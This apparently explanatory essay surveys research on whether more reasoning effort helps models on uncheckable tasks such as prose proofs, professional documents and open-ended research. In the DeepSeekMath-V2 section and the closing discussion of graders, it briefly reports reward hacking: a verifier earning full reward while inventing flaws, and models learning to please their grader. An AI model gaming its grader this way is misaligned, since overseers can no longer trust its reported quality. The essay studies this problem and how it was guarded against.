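A longer chain of thought needs no verifier, so it could in principle help with any kind of work. But Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found simple questions on which longer reasoning made answers worse. In one set, the user has an apple and an orange and asks how many fruits they have, but adds irrelevant statements about probabilities. The right answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, and 85–90% with long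 reasoning. When the distraction was Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 stayed about as accurate on the probability questions and improved with longer reasoning on the Python ones.

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell much further, from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but the test was weaker. Gema and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length, without telling the model how long to think. An answer may be long because the model was already confused, so the fall does not show that length caused the errors. When the prompt set the reasoning budget, R1 no longer showed this fall, but Opus 4 still got worse.

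Gema and colleagues had to design these questions specially. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning. In a task about students' grades, longer reasoning led models towards misleading clues, but a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. A program can mark all these tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about work that no program can check. Without an answer key, a user could have paid for the longer reasoning and not noticed that the answers had got worse.

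*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) concludes that longer reasoning is not yet effective for questions a model has to answer from memory. Thinking for longer can't help a model recall a fact it never learned.

Newer models don't always benefit from more reasoning either. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests how well models handle words such as "this" and "here", whose meaning depends on the context. GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at its highest effort setting. But scores fell when effort was raised from high to maximum for Claude Opus 4.6, from low to high for Gemini 3 Pro, and from medium to high for Gemini 3 Flash. At low effort, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.965 for 0.3 cents a question, a higher score than GPT-5.2 reached at any setting. In *English Word Sense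 Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), where models had to pick the right sense of a word, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.7% at the lowest of its four effort levels and 94.6% at the highest.

These results come from different tasks than the ones Gema and colleagues used, so they do not show whether current models still go wrong on those. But a cheap setting sometimes already does as well as maximum effort, which makes maximum effort a poor preview of later capabilities in those cases.

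Only later events can settle whether a forecast was right. *FutureSim* (2026) replays past world events and tests how well agents predict them. GPT-5.5 became more accurate as its reasoning effort rose to the high setting, but did not improve further at extra-high. It also used its tools far more at high effort, so some of the gain may have come from looking things up. Because the events have already happened, a program can score the predictions at once. Developers could train models on those scores, but they can't do the same for a strategy whose results will take years to appear.

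### Marking proofs written in prose

In mathematics, we can compare proofs written in a formal language, which a program can check, with proofs written in prose, which it cannot. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures that researchers had translated into a formal language. Models resolved 147 of them at $50 per conjecture. The expected number at $200 is about 216, and the success rate showed no clear sign of levelling off.

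Someone has to read a prose proof, and experts are expensive. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of automated marking for university-level proofs, needed 48 expert evaluators and over 1,000 hours of their work. Experts also disagree. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two people each give 48 olympiad solutions a mark out of seven. Their marks were identical for 58% of the solutions and within one point for 85%. None of the 20 language models in the study agreed with the human marks as closely as the two people agreed with each other. The solutions covered only six problems, and the researchers had planted the errors in them, so models might do better or worse on natural mistakes.

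Raw agreement can also make a useless grader look good. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), about 30% of the proofs deserve a pass, so a grader that failed every proof would agree with the human decision 71.5% of the time.

In November 2025, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek described a model that had learned to write proofs using feedback from a trained verifier (*DeepSeekMath-V2*). They first had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, then used reinforcement learning to train the verifier to match those scores. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematicians'. This meant the verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score, even if it invented the flaws it reported.

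Shao and colleagues closed this gap by training a second grader to judge whether the flaws the verifier reported were real, and multiplying the verifier's reward by that grader's rating. The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

The verifier then took the place of an answer key. About three-quarters of the proof-writing model's reward depended on the proof, and the rest on how accurately the model assessed its own work. As this model improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed harder training examples. Shao and colleagues ran many checks on each new proof, confirmed the criticisms with further checks and used the results as training labels. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human marking entirely.

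The model also attempted contest problems with much more compute. It wrote 64 proofs for each problem and checked each proof 64 times. It then revised each of the 64 best proofs eight times, using a different criticism each time, which produced 512 new proofs per round. With up to 16 rounds, it could write about 8,000 proofs per problem. The search ended early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians confirmed that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90.

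Repeated checking avoids part of the problem that Stroebl and colleagues described. A fixed set of tests will accept the same wrong program every time, but a model may miss an error on one reading and find it on the next. If each check misses an error nine times out of ten and the checks are independent, a flawed proof will pass all 64 only about once in 850 cases. However, all the checks come from the same model, so an error that it cannot recognise will pass every one.

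The mathematicians marked only the best final proofs, so their marks do not show how much the spending added. Shao and colleagues did measure this on problems from the 2024 olympiad shortlist. Average scores, as judged by their own verifier, rose substantially as they allowed more revisions, up to seven.

### How soon smaller models could write the proofs

Four months after DeepSeek's paper, Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reported a gold-medal result on the same olympiad with a model of 30 billion parameters, compared with 685 billion for DeepSeekMath-V2. But the problems had been public for about eight months by then, so the model could have seen solutions in training.

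In April 2026, an even smaller model came close to DeepSeekMath-V2 on other proof problems. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) started with a model with 4 billion parameters and trained it to imitate 7,500 of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs. They then used reinforcement learning, with a separate model marking each proof against a *rubric*, a list of what earns and loses marks. Finally, they had the trained model write many attempts, summarise them and try again.

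| Model | IMO-ProofBench (proofs) | ProofBench (proofs) | IMO-AnswerBench (final answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitating DeepSeekMath-V2 | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| QED-Nano, one attempt | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| QED-Nano, many attempts | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9% | 60.6% | 75.8% |

On IMO-ProofBench, QED-Nano gained 17 points by using 22 times as many tokens. A different model, Gemini 3 Pro, graded the proofs, so the scores are independent evidence that using more tokens improves prose proofs. With one attempt, QED-Nano scored 18 points below DeepSeekMath-V2.

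A small model that needs this many tokens may not use less computation than a large one. DeepSeek's models of that generation use about 37 billion of their parameters for each token. By a rough count of parameters times tokens, QED-Nano's 2 million tokens per problem took about 1.7 times as much computation as one DeepSeekMath-V2 attempt at its full length of 128,000 tokens. If the larger model's score came from single attempts, QED-Nano matched its quality without using less computation. However, Qu and colleagues estimate that QED-Nano costs at most a third as much to run as Gemini 3 Pro, a commercial model that scored 58.7%.

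Gemini 3 Pro had also written the rubrics used in training, so QED-Nano might have learned to write in ways that raise that grader's marks. An experienced evaluator on the team read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign of this. The evaluator agreed with most of the marks but found some slightly generous. The one large disagreement was over a long calculation that the evaluator judged wrong.

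The 2026 olympiad is a cleaner test because its problems were new. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that used three versions of an open Nvidia model to write, check and revise proofs in prose. It scored 30 points out of 42, enough for gold. The run was still expensive, with a separate high-compute stage just to choose which proofs to submit.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of five models on the same problems. A second model audited each proof, and three former medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem using Anthropic's own coding agent. GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points in its developer's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, a system designed for long tasks. But the weaker models never solved Problem 3 in 18 runs, whether they used an ordinary agent or AutoFyn.

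Fable 5's result is the closest to a match. About a year after the first gold-medal runs, an agent that customers could buy solved every problem in an olympiad. DeepSeek's search had solved five of the six problems in the previous one. However, the problems change each year, and Fable 5 is not a cheap model. For prose proofs, the evidence supports a gap of about a year between the first gold-medal runs and an ordinary product, but it does not show how much the price fell.

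### Professional documents and medical answers

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on professional work from 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the material for the tasks. More reasoning effort, more background information and better software around the model all improved the results. The best models also improved roughly linearly over time and were approaching the quality of experts' work.

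Both parts of the preview argument could therefore hold for professional documents, but these findings do not show how long the lead time is. To do more than guess at it for a legal draft or a business report, a forecaster would also need to know what a high-effort result cost and when a later model matched it for less. Evaluators could find this out by testing each new model at several budgets, on the same tasks and with the same graders. They could use GDPval or the *Remote Labor Index* benchmark (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which measures how much remote work AI can automate.

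In the AI Security Institute's HealthBench results, newer models gave better medical answers with fewer tokens. The older models had stopped improving when given more tokens, so an expensive run of an older model would have previewed very little of the newer models' improvement.

### Research questions without a known answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested work that is much harder to specify. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model expects. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The original authors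 then graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The two agents had no trouble with the engineering. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible and close to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both wrote papers around weak negative results.

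More money would probably not have changed this, because both agents finished with over half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software. That agent spent the full amount in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

Reasoning effort affected the quality of the papers. In trial runs with reasoning turned off, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that Kirgis and colleagues did not send them to the authors. The team tentatively thinks that even more reasoning might help, but that more time or resources would not.

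The final runs were expensive but previewed no capability, since they produced no successful result for a cheaper model to match. They are weak evidence about what later models will do. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. They studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Still, the reviews were so negative that bias alone is unlikely to explain them.

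In an earlier experiment by members of the team, a similar agent with an older model had built and released an iPhone app on its own. The contrast suggests that agents struggle more with deciding what is worth doing than with the length of a project.

### Whether better graders could extend the argument

DeepSeekMath-V2 and QED-Nano show that a model can learn from a grader when no program can check its work. Qu and colleagues expect their method to work in other fields where people can write rubrics. Their rubrics divide seven points among the main steps of a proof, list claims that earn no points, and specify deductions. People could write similar rubrics for reports or legal drafts.

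Model graders also improve when they use more inference compute. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write an argument for each possible mark from 0 to 7, then run more checks on the marks that seemed most promising or that it had tested least. On a standard measure, its agreement with human markers was 26% higher than that of the best earlier grader.

Some ability may transfer from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, even without a rubric. More reasoning effort helped on *GDPval* and in forecasting, which would be evidence of transfer if developers had trained the reasoning mainly on mathematics and code. Developers do not publish enough about their training to show whether they did.

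Results on proofs are a reason not to rely on such transfer. Before training on proofs, QED-Nano's starting model scored 56% on olympiad problems with a final answer but only 20% on IMO-ProofBench. Its proofs often contained circular arguments and other obvious flaws, which the evaluator blamed on too much training for final answers. Transfer in the other direction worked better, as reinforcement learning on proofs alone raised the score on final-answer problems by 10 points.

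A model trained against a grader learns whatever the grader rewards, including its mistakes. DeepSeek had to guard against this when its verifier could earn full reward while reporting flaws that did not exist. A cheap model trained on the accepted answers from an expensive run could also inherit that run's errors, and checking with the same grader would not reveal them.

Writing a rubric also requires knowing in advance what a good answer contains. Olympiad problems come with official solutions, but a programmer may discover what a client needs only after building part of the product, and a researcher cannot list the key steps towards a result that nobody has found.

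Even so, the AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

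The strict reviewer's accuracy is also unclear. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Anyone planning to train a research agent on such reviews would first need to test the reviewer on strong unpublished papers as well as weak ones.
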